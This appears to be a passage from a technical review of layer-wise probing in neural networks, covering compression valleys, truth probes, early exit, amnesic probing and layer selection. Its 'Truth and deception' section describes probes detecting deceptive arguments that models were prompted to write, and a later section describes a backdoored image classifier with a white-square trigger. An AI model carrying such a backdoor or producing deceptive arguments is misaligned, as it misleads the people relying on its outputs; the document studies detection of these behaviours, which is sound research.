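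The entropy of a layer's vectors is highest when they spread evenly over many directions, and zero when they all lie on one line. In Pythia-410M, entropy falls sharply in the middle layers and recovers towards the end, a pattern known as a compression valley. BERT's entropy stays high, and Mamba-370M has a flatter curve than Pythia. Among Pythia models with up to a billion parameters, the larger ones have deeper valleys.

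Skean and colleagues propose that left-to-right prediction leads a model to filter out detail in the middle of the network, leaving a compact representation that suits other tasks. In Pythia-410M, the layers' entropy correlates strongly with their task scores. But any two curves that bend near the middle will correlate, even if neither causes the other.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a more specific cause, the massive activations that appear on the first token. Let M be the squared length of that token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. They prove that the largest share satisfies

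p_1 ≥ M / (M + R).

The largest eigenvalue is the greatest total squared length of the vectors along any single direction. This total is at least M along the first token's direction, and the eigenvalues add up to M + R, so the bound follows.

For example, 100 tokens whose vectors have length 1 and are all at right angles to each other have an entropy of log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits. If only the first vector becomes 100 times longer, its share rises to 10,000 / 10,099, or 99%, and the entropy drops to 0.14 bits. By this measure the text has collapsed to almost a single direction, although 99 of its 100 vectors haven't changed.

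The measurements fit this explanation. In six models with up to 8 billion parameters, entropy fell at the layers where the length of the start token's vector jumped, typically by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the first block's feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B from adding anything to the start token, entropy stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They saw the same valley in models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, but measured those models on a single maths question.

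Removing the massive activation from Llama 3 8B also removed its attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives most of the attention from many parts of the network despite carrying little meaning. Attending to it adds almost nothing to the weighted sum, so sinks limit how much the middle layers mix information between tokens. In some models, however, sinks remained after the valley disappeared, so the two don't always depend on each other. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* adds that massive activations keep nearly the same direction once formed, which also makes the representations less diverse.

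Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues build a three-phase theory on these results, in which a model mixes information between tokens in roughly the first 20% of its layers, compresses it until about 85% of the way through, and refines its prediction in the rest. They argue that scores on classification and similar tasks peak in the second phase because these tasks benefit from compressed representations.

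The massive activations explain the valley well, but whether the valley explains the peak in task scores is much less certain. The compression phase covers about two thirds of the network, so almost any peak near the middle would fall inside it. In Llama 3 8B, the valley begins at the first block, so it can't by itself explain why scores peak much later. The most direct test would be to remove the massive activations and recompute the probe curve, but the ablations measured only entropy, sinks and vector lengths.

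Other evidence shows that compressed word vectors can keep useful information. Li and Subramani counted how many directions account for half of the variance among word vectors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the count was 184 at the first layer, 1 in the middle and 9 at the end. Yet probes for inflection remained accurate in the middle, so they must have used directions with very little variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the count fell from 373 to 240 and then 35. It probably didn't dip in the middle because Llama puts a special start token before every text, and that token takes the massive activation but isn't among the words measured. Qwen2.5 normally has no such token, so the first word of the text can take the massive activation instead.

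In Evo, a language model for DNA, the massive activations and the compression begin at layer 11. *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends using layer 10, just before they begin. The recommendation is based partly on the geometry of the layers, so it isn't an independent test of which layer predicts best. Still, if compression itself made a layer useful, one would expect the recommended layer to be 11 or later.

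### Do harder tasks need deeper layers?

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Concept Depth*, tested whether models handle simple concepts in shallow layers and complex ones in deep layers. They trained linear probes on nine models from the Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using nine datasets with two possible answers. To measure difficulty separately, they put the same questions to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in ordinary prompts:

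| Dataset | Accuracy when prompted | Typical shape of the probe curve |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 94% | Rises, then levels off in the middle |
| STSA (film reviews) | 90% | Rises, then levels off in the middle |
| Cities (where cities are) | 77% | Rises, then levels off in the middle |
| HateEval (hateful tweets) | 76% | Levels off early |
| StrategyQA (multi-step questions) | 70% | Peaks in the middle, then falls |
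| Sarcasm (news headlines) | 66% | Rises, then levels off in the middle |
| CommonClaim (general knowledge) | 56% | Levels off early |
| Counterfact (true and false facts) | 53% | Improves slowly, into the deeper layers |
| Coinflip (tracking a coin) | 51% | Peaks in the middle, then falls |

Jin and colleagues conclude that harder tasks need deeper layers, but the table supports this only loosely. CommonClaim is among the hardest datasets when prompted, yet its curve levels off earlier than the film-review curve. Jin and colleagues count Sarcasm as easy, although it is harder than StrategyQA by the same measure. They also partly define easy datasets as those where probes succeed in the early or middle layers, so their conclusion is partly true by definition.

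A curve can also level off early because the probe never learns much. Adding layers then makes no difference, so the task seems to need only the early layers even though no layer solves it. The position of a plateau is therefore informative only when reported with the accuracy reached there.

Their formula for the point where a curve levels off gives the deepest layer at which accuracy changed by less than 3% from the layer before. On any curve that ends in a plateau, that is the last layer, so the earlier points they report must come from a different rule.

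The two reasoning datasets are the clearest exception to a steady rise, because accuracy on them falls in the later layers of all the models. The evidence from Coinflip is weak because only a fifth of its 500 examples were used for testing, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about five points. StrategyQA is more than four times as large and shows the same pattern. Accuracy on it peaks in the middle layers, so the deepest layers are not necessarily the best for a difficult task.

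Within the same family, larger models generally reached their plateau at a smaller fraction of their depth and had higher peak accuracy. All nine models date from 2023 or early 2024, so it is unclear whether this holds for current models.

### Truth and deception

Probes for truth and deception tend to score highest between a third and three quarters of the way through a network. Bürger and colleagues' results on true and false statements, as summarised in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), are at the early end of this range. The middle layers of Llama-3-8B best predicted whether a statement was true. After further processing of the vectors, a classifier based on layer 12 of 32 reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut statements.

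In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied deception in text that language models wrote themselves. They had six models from the Qwen2.5 family, including two DeepSeek versions trained to reason at length, argue for right and wrong answers to exam questions. A linear probe on the final token then classified each argument as deceptive or not. Accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two thirds of the way through the network and declined slightly after that.

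| What the probe detects | Model | Best depth | Score there |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | Llama-3-8B | Layer 12 of 32 | 94% accuracy |
| Deceptive arguments | Qwen2.5, 7B and 14B | About two thirds | About 80% accuracy |
| Deceptive arguments | DeepSeek version, 7B | About two thirds | About 90% accuracy |

In Chen and colleagues' study of made-up references, the best layer for detecting invented author names was also in the second half of the network, and the best layer for detecting invented titles was the last. These labels all concern falsehood, but detecting that someone else's sentence is false is a different task from detecting that the model's own output argues for a wrong answer, so there is no reason to expect a single "truth layer".

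The deception label is also questionable, because the prompt told the models to argue for wrong answers. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that this may not capture real deception. A probe could succeed by detecting the instruction or the weakness of the argument. In the smallest models, with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy stayed around chance, so the layer where it peaked means little.

The low scores in the first layers may come from how the prompts end rather than from a lack of understanding. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) probed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the true-or-false answer it would give under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. At layer 1, logistic regression scored 49.50% under all three, with no variation between runs. A probe gets this kind of result when it gives every example the same answer, which would fit prompts that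 all end with the same token.

The best layer varies with the label and the model, so each truth probe needs its own search over layers. *Latent Fact-Checking* (2026), a method for detecting misinformation, searches for the best layer on a validation set and then retrains the classifier at that layer. The models in the table and in Chen and colleagues' study are all open-weight and have at most 32 billion parameters, so the best layers for truth probes may be different in the strongest current systems.

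## What a rise or a fall shows, and how a layer is chosen

A falling layer curve has several possible causes, and the curve alone can't separate them. The way to tell them apart is to change one thing about the probe or the vectors and measure again:

| Possible cause | Follow-up | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The layer has lost the information | Train a much stronger probe on the layer's whole state | The strong probe's score falls too |
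| The information has become harder to read linearly | Train a stronger probe on the same vectors | The strong probe's score holds up |
| The information has moved to other positions | Use another readout | The fall disappears at another position or in the mean |
| The measurement has changed | Match the layers' width, scale and normalisation | The fall disappears |

If a strong probe also fails, that is only weak evidence of lost information, because the probe may have had too little data. In decoder-only language models, Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem makes real loss very unlikely, since the last token's final vector still identifies the whole prompt. A strong probe may also succeed because it learned the task itself, so *Pareto Probing* (2020) recommends weighing accuracy against the probe's complexity. A conditional probe, which also receives an earlier layer's vector, can show whether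 a lower-scoring layer still adds something new.

Measurement errors are easy to overlook. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) reports that an earlier version of the work normalised the last hidden state again after the library had already done so. The output head reproduced the model's own top prediction from these vectors for only 16% to 88% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. Ruscio and Thompson also withdrew their earlier claim of a split between model families once they had measured the last layer correctly.

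### Layers that do nothing

A flat stretch can reveal layers that the network doesn't use, as in the 128-layer network that Alain and Bengio built with a skip connection around its first half. They expected the second half to become useful first and wanted to see whether the first half would become useful later. After 2,000 training batches, the first half was still not useful, although its weights weren't zero. The training loss alone would not have revealed the problem, because the network was learning the task.

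A flat stretch at a high score is harder to interpret. In a residual network, the score stays level whether a block adds nothing or adds something unrelated to the probed label. Deleting the whole stretch and checking the network's output can distinguish these cases.

### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

A network can also classify an input correctly at an intermediate layer and then misclassify it at the output. Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018), in *Shallow-Deep Networks*, call this the destructive effect of "overthinking". They attached six small classifiers to each of several image networks, after roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the computation. Each pools the layer's output and applies a single fully connected layer, so it is close to a linear probe.

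One of the networks, VGG-16, correctly classified 59% of the test images in Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. For another 16% of the images, about two fifths of the network's errors, the final answer was wrong but at least one of the six internal classifiers was right. The layer curve barely shows this, because accuracy fell only from 59.3% at the last internal classifier to 58.6% at the network's output. A curve can therefore be almost monotone even if the network misclassifies many inputs that an internal classifier got right.

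But most of that 16% isn't recoverable. Counting an image as correct if any of seven classifiers gets it right amounts to allowing seven guesses, which would raise the total even if the classifiers disagreed at random. In practice, the stopping point has to be chosen without knowing the answer. Kaya and colleagues stopped at the first classifier whose confidence passed a threshold, a method called early exit. This raised VGG-16's accuracy to at most 60.4%. The correct answers that later layers replaced with wrong ones had an average confidence of only about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct answers.

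Early exit is more useful for saving computation, at least on easy tasks. With at most half the usual computation, VGG-16 reached 92.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.1% for the full network. On Tiny ImageNet, the same limit reduced accuracy to 44.2%. Training the internal classifiers together with the network raised this to 56.2%.

Kaya and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy whose cause was known in advance. They used a VGG-16 with a backdoor, a hidden flaw that made it label almost any image as a dog if a small white square appeared in the corner. On images with the square, the fourth internal classifier was right 87% of the time, the fifth 76%, the sixth 38% and the final one 12%. The late layers had learned to override a correct answer, and early exit restored accuracy to 84%.

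Language models show a similar pattern when their prompts contain mistakes. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models worked examples of a classification task in which every label was wrong, then applied the logit lens at each layer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, accuracy was similar with correct and incorrect examples up to layer 13. After that, it rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. They also removed the contribution of all late layers and averaged accuracy over 14 datasets:

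| Model | False examples, full model | False examples, late layers removed | Correct examples, full model | Correct examples, late layers removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 61.7% | 62.2% |

The standard errors are about 1.5 points, so the gain is large and clear only for GPT-J. In that model, removing just the late attention heads had almost the same effect (47.6%), while removing just the late feed-forward networks had little effect (38.0%). Halawi and colleagues traced much of the fall to heads that copy labels from the earlier examples.

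The label in this experiment is the true class, but the model was trained to continue text. If every example in a prompt follows the same wrong pattern, continuing the pattern is a reasonable prediction. The accuracy curve then falls, even though the late layers may be doing what they were trained to do. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses this effect as a safeguard. On most of its datasets, a model that could stop early did better than the full model when the context was misleading, and for some thresholds it did not do significantly worse when the context was helpful.

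Early exit would fail on tasks that need the last layers. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found that in a 44-layer model, the correct result of a large addition appeared only around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply again at the last layer. For smaller sums, the correct result appeared as early as layer 26.

### Readable answers that the model doesn't give

Ruscio and Thompson looked for the same pattern in factual questions. For each question that a model got wrong, they checked whether the first token of the correct answer was readable in the middle layers, meaning that it scored higher than up to eight wrong answers of the same type, such as other cities. In eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the logit lens found a readable correct answer in 23% to 42% of the failures. A trained probe found one in 27% to 31%, compared with 10% to 15% for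 a control probe trained on random labels. The logit lens and the trained probe often differed on which answers were readable. When a version of the tuned lens was included, all three methods agreed on only 10% to 16% of the failures.

Readable answers also weren't closer to becoming the output. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final vector to give the correct token as much support as correct answers typically get. This made that token the top choice in 83% to 92% of failures. The edit worked less often on readable answers than on unreadable ones that started equally far behind, though it should have worked more often on them if they had been nearly selected already.

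The correct answer can remain readable through the final layer even when the model answers incorrectly. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a linear probe on that layer, using only trials in which the model had chosen the wrong candidate. In one setting, the probe identified the right candidate 74% of the time, where chance was about 2%.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, reports an extreme case. Llama-3.2-1B answers 8 when asked how many times "apple" appears in a list of ten. Yet a linear probe on the last token predicts the number of repetitions with an R² above 0.99 from the first block onwards. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly until a feed-forward network near the end overwrites it. Zeroing that network's output changes the answer, so the network contributes to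 the error.

The probe result is weaker evidence of a correct count than it appears, because the number of repetitions also determines the prompt's length, and the probe could be decoding length instead. Just before the block in question, the logit lens ranked 12 highest, which is also wrong. The score of −0.17 at the embedding layer is an artefact of the readout. If the last token is the same in every prompt, the probe can only predict the mean of its training prompts. With 13 prompts and each one held out in turn, that gives an R² of 1 − (13/12)² = −0.17. The jump from −0.17 to 0.99 is therefore weak evidence about how the model counts.

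### Removing information to see whether the network uses it

A probe can succeed on information that the network never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Even so, a probe on one of these encoders identified tense with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for an encoder trained on equally many ordinary pairs.

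Most of this information came from the word vectors that the encoders started with. When Ravichander and colleagues used random starting vectors and the full training set, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%. They studied whole-sentence vectors instead of successive layers, but a layer curve can mislead in the same way, because a score can stay high through many layers only because they have not erased information that was already in the input.

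A more direct test is to remove the information and see whether the network's output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, projected the vectors so that the directions it used were gone, and repeated this until no linear classifier could beat guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction head. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting the words was about 94% before any removal:

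| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
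| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could locate phrase boundaries well, but removing the information about those boundaries did no harm. Part-of-speech information mattered a great deal, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is less clear, because the removal took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. That destroys nearly everything, and removing the same number of random directions did almost as much damage.

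Elazar and colleagues report that a property's probe accuracy was essentially unrelated to its importance for word prediction, with a rank correlation of 0.085. But with only six properties, the correlation would need to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a probe can read a property that is unimportant for word prediction.

This experiment tests only what the output head uses from the last layer. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them at the end. When they masked the words to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases end did lower accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. Testing whether a middle layer's information is used requires removing it there and running the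 remaining layers. Even then, a later nonlinear layer could recover the property, because the method removes only what a linear classifier can find.

Ruscio and Thompson ran such a test at the layer where the correct answer was most readable. Removing the answer's direction there lowered the answer's final score, relative to that of the model's wrong choice, by 1.4 to 3.5 logits (the scores that softmax converts to probabilities). Removing a random direction changed this relative score by less than 0.1 logits. The models therefore used the readable evidence, but not enough to select the answer.

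### Removing and swapping whole layers

Removing a whole layer tests its importance without a probe. In a residual network, this means letting the residual stream skip one block. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) did this for each layer of a language model that answers questions about sound. Skipping the first layer lowered accuracy by 65 percentage points, while skipping any interior layer lowered it by at most 10. The test used 40 clips, so 10 points is four clips.

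Removing several layers together can do substantial harm even when removing any one of them does little. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, removed layers from GPT-2 Medium and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. Removing layers 5, 13 and 15 one at a time raised perplexity by 5.1%, 6.5% and 5.4%, which sum to 17.0%. Removing all three together raised it by 22.3%.

Garcia mainly studies what it means for two layers to be equivalent. A replacement test copies one layer's weights into the other's place, so the same layer runs twice. An interchange test swaps the two layers. In both tests, the distance between the layers is the average KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its new ones. For replacement, Garcia tries both directions and takes the larger value.

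The two tests can disagree even in a very simple network. Suppose one block always adds the vector a to the residual stream x, and the next always adds b:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | x + a + b |
| Interchange the blocks | x + b + a |
| Replace the second with a copy of the first | x + 2a |
| Delete the second | x + a |

Interchanging the two blocks leaves the output unchanged, so they are perfectly equivalent by that test. Replacing one with the other changes the output unless a and b are equal, and deleting the second block removes b. A low interchange distance shows that the order of two layers doesn't matter, but not that either is redundant.

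In practice, interchange still predicted removal costs well in one of Garcia's main comparisons. Garcia used each test to choose three layers to remove from two models with about 8 billion parameters:

| Selection method | Perplexity increase, Qwen3-8B | Perplexity increase, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | 10.2% | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 48.1% | 39.1% |
| SLEB (rechecks the model after each removal) | 11.2% | 28.3% |
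| Block influence (removes layers that change the vectors least) | 20.3% | 489.5% |
| One random choice | 17.2% | 40.4% |

In Qwen3-8B, the two tests choose different layers, and removing those chosen by replacement raises perplexity nearly five times as much as removing those chosen by interchange. In Llama-3.1-8B the tests tie, but neither does noticeably better than a random choice. Interchange's result on Qwen3-8B also depends on choosing layers close together. When Garcia spread out the three removed layers, perplexity rose by 15.3%, not much less than with the random choice.

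Layer similarity can be a misleading measure of importance, because a small change to the vectors can be essential to what later layers compute. Block influence chose layers 2, 3 and 5 of Llama-3.1-8B because they changed the residual stream little, but removing them ruined the model. CKA had a similar problem on Qwen3-8B, where removing the layers it selected lowered performance by 24.3%.

These results apply to predicting Wikipedia text. A layer that seems redundant by this measure may still matter for arithmetic, and a layer that lowers a probe's score may be necessary for writing fluent text.

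### Choosing and combining layers with labels

With labelled data, the simplest way to choose a layer is to probe them all and take the one whose probe performs best on a separate selection set. But this selects only one layer, and different layers may make different parts of the label accessible.

In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra and colleagues propose choosing several layers together. Their method, Layer-wise Optimal Embedding Selection (LOES), uses a fifth of the training data and works as follows:

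1. Fit a ridge regression from each layer's vectors to the labels, and choose the layer with the best combination of low error and evenly spread variance.
2. From every remaining layer, subtract the part that the chosen layers can already predict linearly.
3. Fit a ridge regression from what is left to the part of the labels that is still unexplained, and choose the layer with the lowest score.
4. Update the prediction and repeat until there are three or four layers.
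5. Join the chosen layers' vectors and train a linear classifier on them.

The score in step 3 is

score = error + α(1 − isotropy) + γ · redundancy − η · spread.

Isotropy is the average eigenvalue of the layer's covariance matrix divided by the standard deviation of the eigenvalues, so it is high when variance is distributed evenly over many directions. Redundancy measures overlap with the chosen layers. Spread is the average area of triangles between class averages, and the method leaves it out when the target is a number. The weights are normally α = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 0.1 or 0.

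In step 4, LOES fits each newly chosen layer to the original labels instead of the unexplained part, then adds its prediction to the total. If two layers each predicted the labels Y perfectly, the total would be 2Y and the "unexplained" part would be −Y, as large as it was at the start. From the third layer on, the error term may therefore reward predicting what the chosen layers already predict.

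On MTOP, which sorts spoken requests by subject, ModernBERT's accuracy rose from 78.1% with the last layer to 94.5% with four LOES layers. However, four random layers reached 93.9%, while the last four reached only 79.2%, so most of the gain comes from using layers at different depths, and the selection rule adds little. Four layers also give the classifier four times as many features, so the gain over the last layer doesn't show that a combination beats one well-chosen layer.

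In an exhaustive search of the 220 possible sets of three layers in BERT-base, the set LOES chose came within 1.16 and 1.69 points of the best set on two tasks. A simpler method is to train a probe on each layer for five passes and join the top four layers. On ModernBERT, this did slightly better than LOES (94.6% on MTOP) but took 14 minutes, compared with 5 seconds for LOES.

LOES helped least when the task was close to the network's training. DeiT, an image transformer trained on ImageNet, scored 98.6% with its last layer on Mini-ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet, and 98.4% with LOES. On photographs of car models, LOES raised DeiT's accuracy from 38.9% to 58.0%. In wav2vec 2.0, LOES selected the first four layers for detecting fake speech, which raised accuracy from 90.9% to 98.8%, and layers 5 to 8 for recognising emotion, which raised it from 37.8% to 69.1%.

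### Choosing a layer without labels

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra and colleagues try to choose a layer from the shape of its vectors alone. Their Stable Geometry Index (SGI) uses a tenth of the unlabelled examples and gives each layer the score

G = R + C + S + P.

- C, for capacity, is high when many directions contribute to the vectors. It is based on the effective rank, exp(−Σ π_i log π_i), where π_i is each singular value's share of their sum. If k directions contribute equally and the others nothing, the effective rank is k.
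- R, for residual, is high when the singular values do not follow a power law, meaning a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes.
- S, for stability, is high when the largest singular value isn't too many times the smallest and neighbouring points spread out in many directions.
- P, for depth, is proportional to d⁴(1 − d), where d is the layer's relative depth. It peaks at d = 0.8.

SGI rescales each ingredient across the layers of one network and chooses the layer with the highest total. A poorer power-law fit raises a layer's total, although the abstract presents "power-law fit quality" as a good predictor of a layer's quality, which could suggest that a close fit is desirable.

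Over the 383 encoder comparisons, choosing a layer by SGI gained 1.20 points over using the last layer, or 40% of the 3.00 points possible. SGI found the best layer in 28.5% of cases, while the last layer was best in 23.5%. Effective rank alone gained 0.45 points, and SGI without the capacity term gained nothing. Without the depth term, the gain fell to 0.73 points, so a good part of SGI's gain comes from a general preference for late-middle layers.

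The published formula also scored higher than every variant that Batra and colleagues tried on the same 383 comparisons, so 1.20 may be slightly too high. The average gains of 0.89 to 5.11 points in a separate test on four larger models are reassuring.

SGI is computed without task labels, on the main assumption that a layer's geometry indicates its usefulness for whatever task comes next. For a given set of texts, model and readout, it therefore selects the same layer for every task. If topic is easiest to read from layer 3 and grammar from layer 8, that selection must be wrong for at least one of them. With even a modest number of labels, a probe can be trained for each task, so the chosen layer can differ between tasks.

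SGI's average gain also combines very different results across settings. SGI gained 2.48 points with mean pooling and 0.58 with the special token. In encoder–decoder models it gained 6.51 points, but the best layer was still 5.91 points ahead. In decoder-only models it gained just 0.11 points, but it was tested there only on multiple-choice questions, not on the text-embedding tasks where their middle layers have a larger lead.
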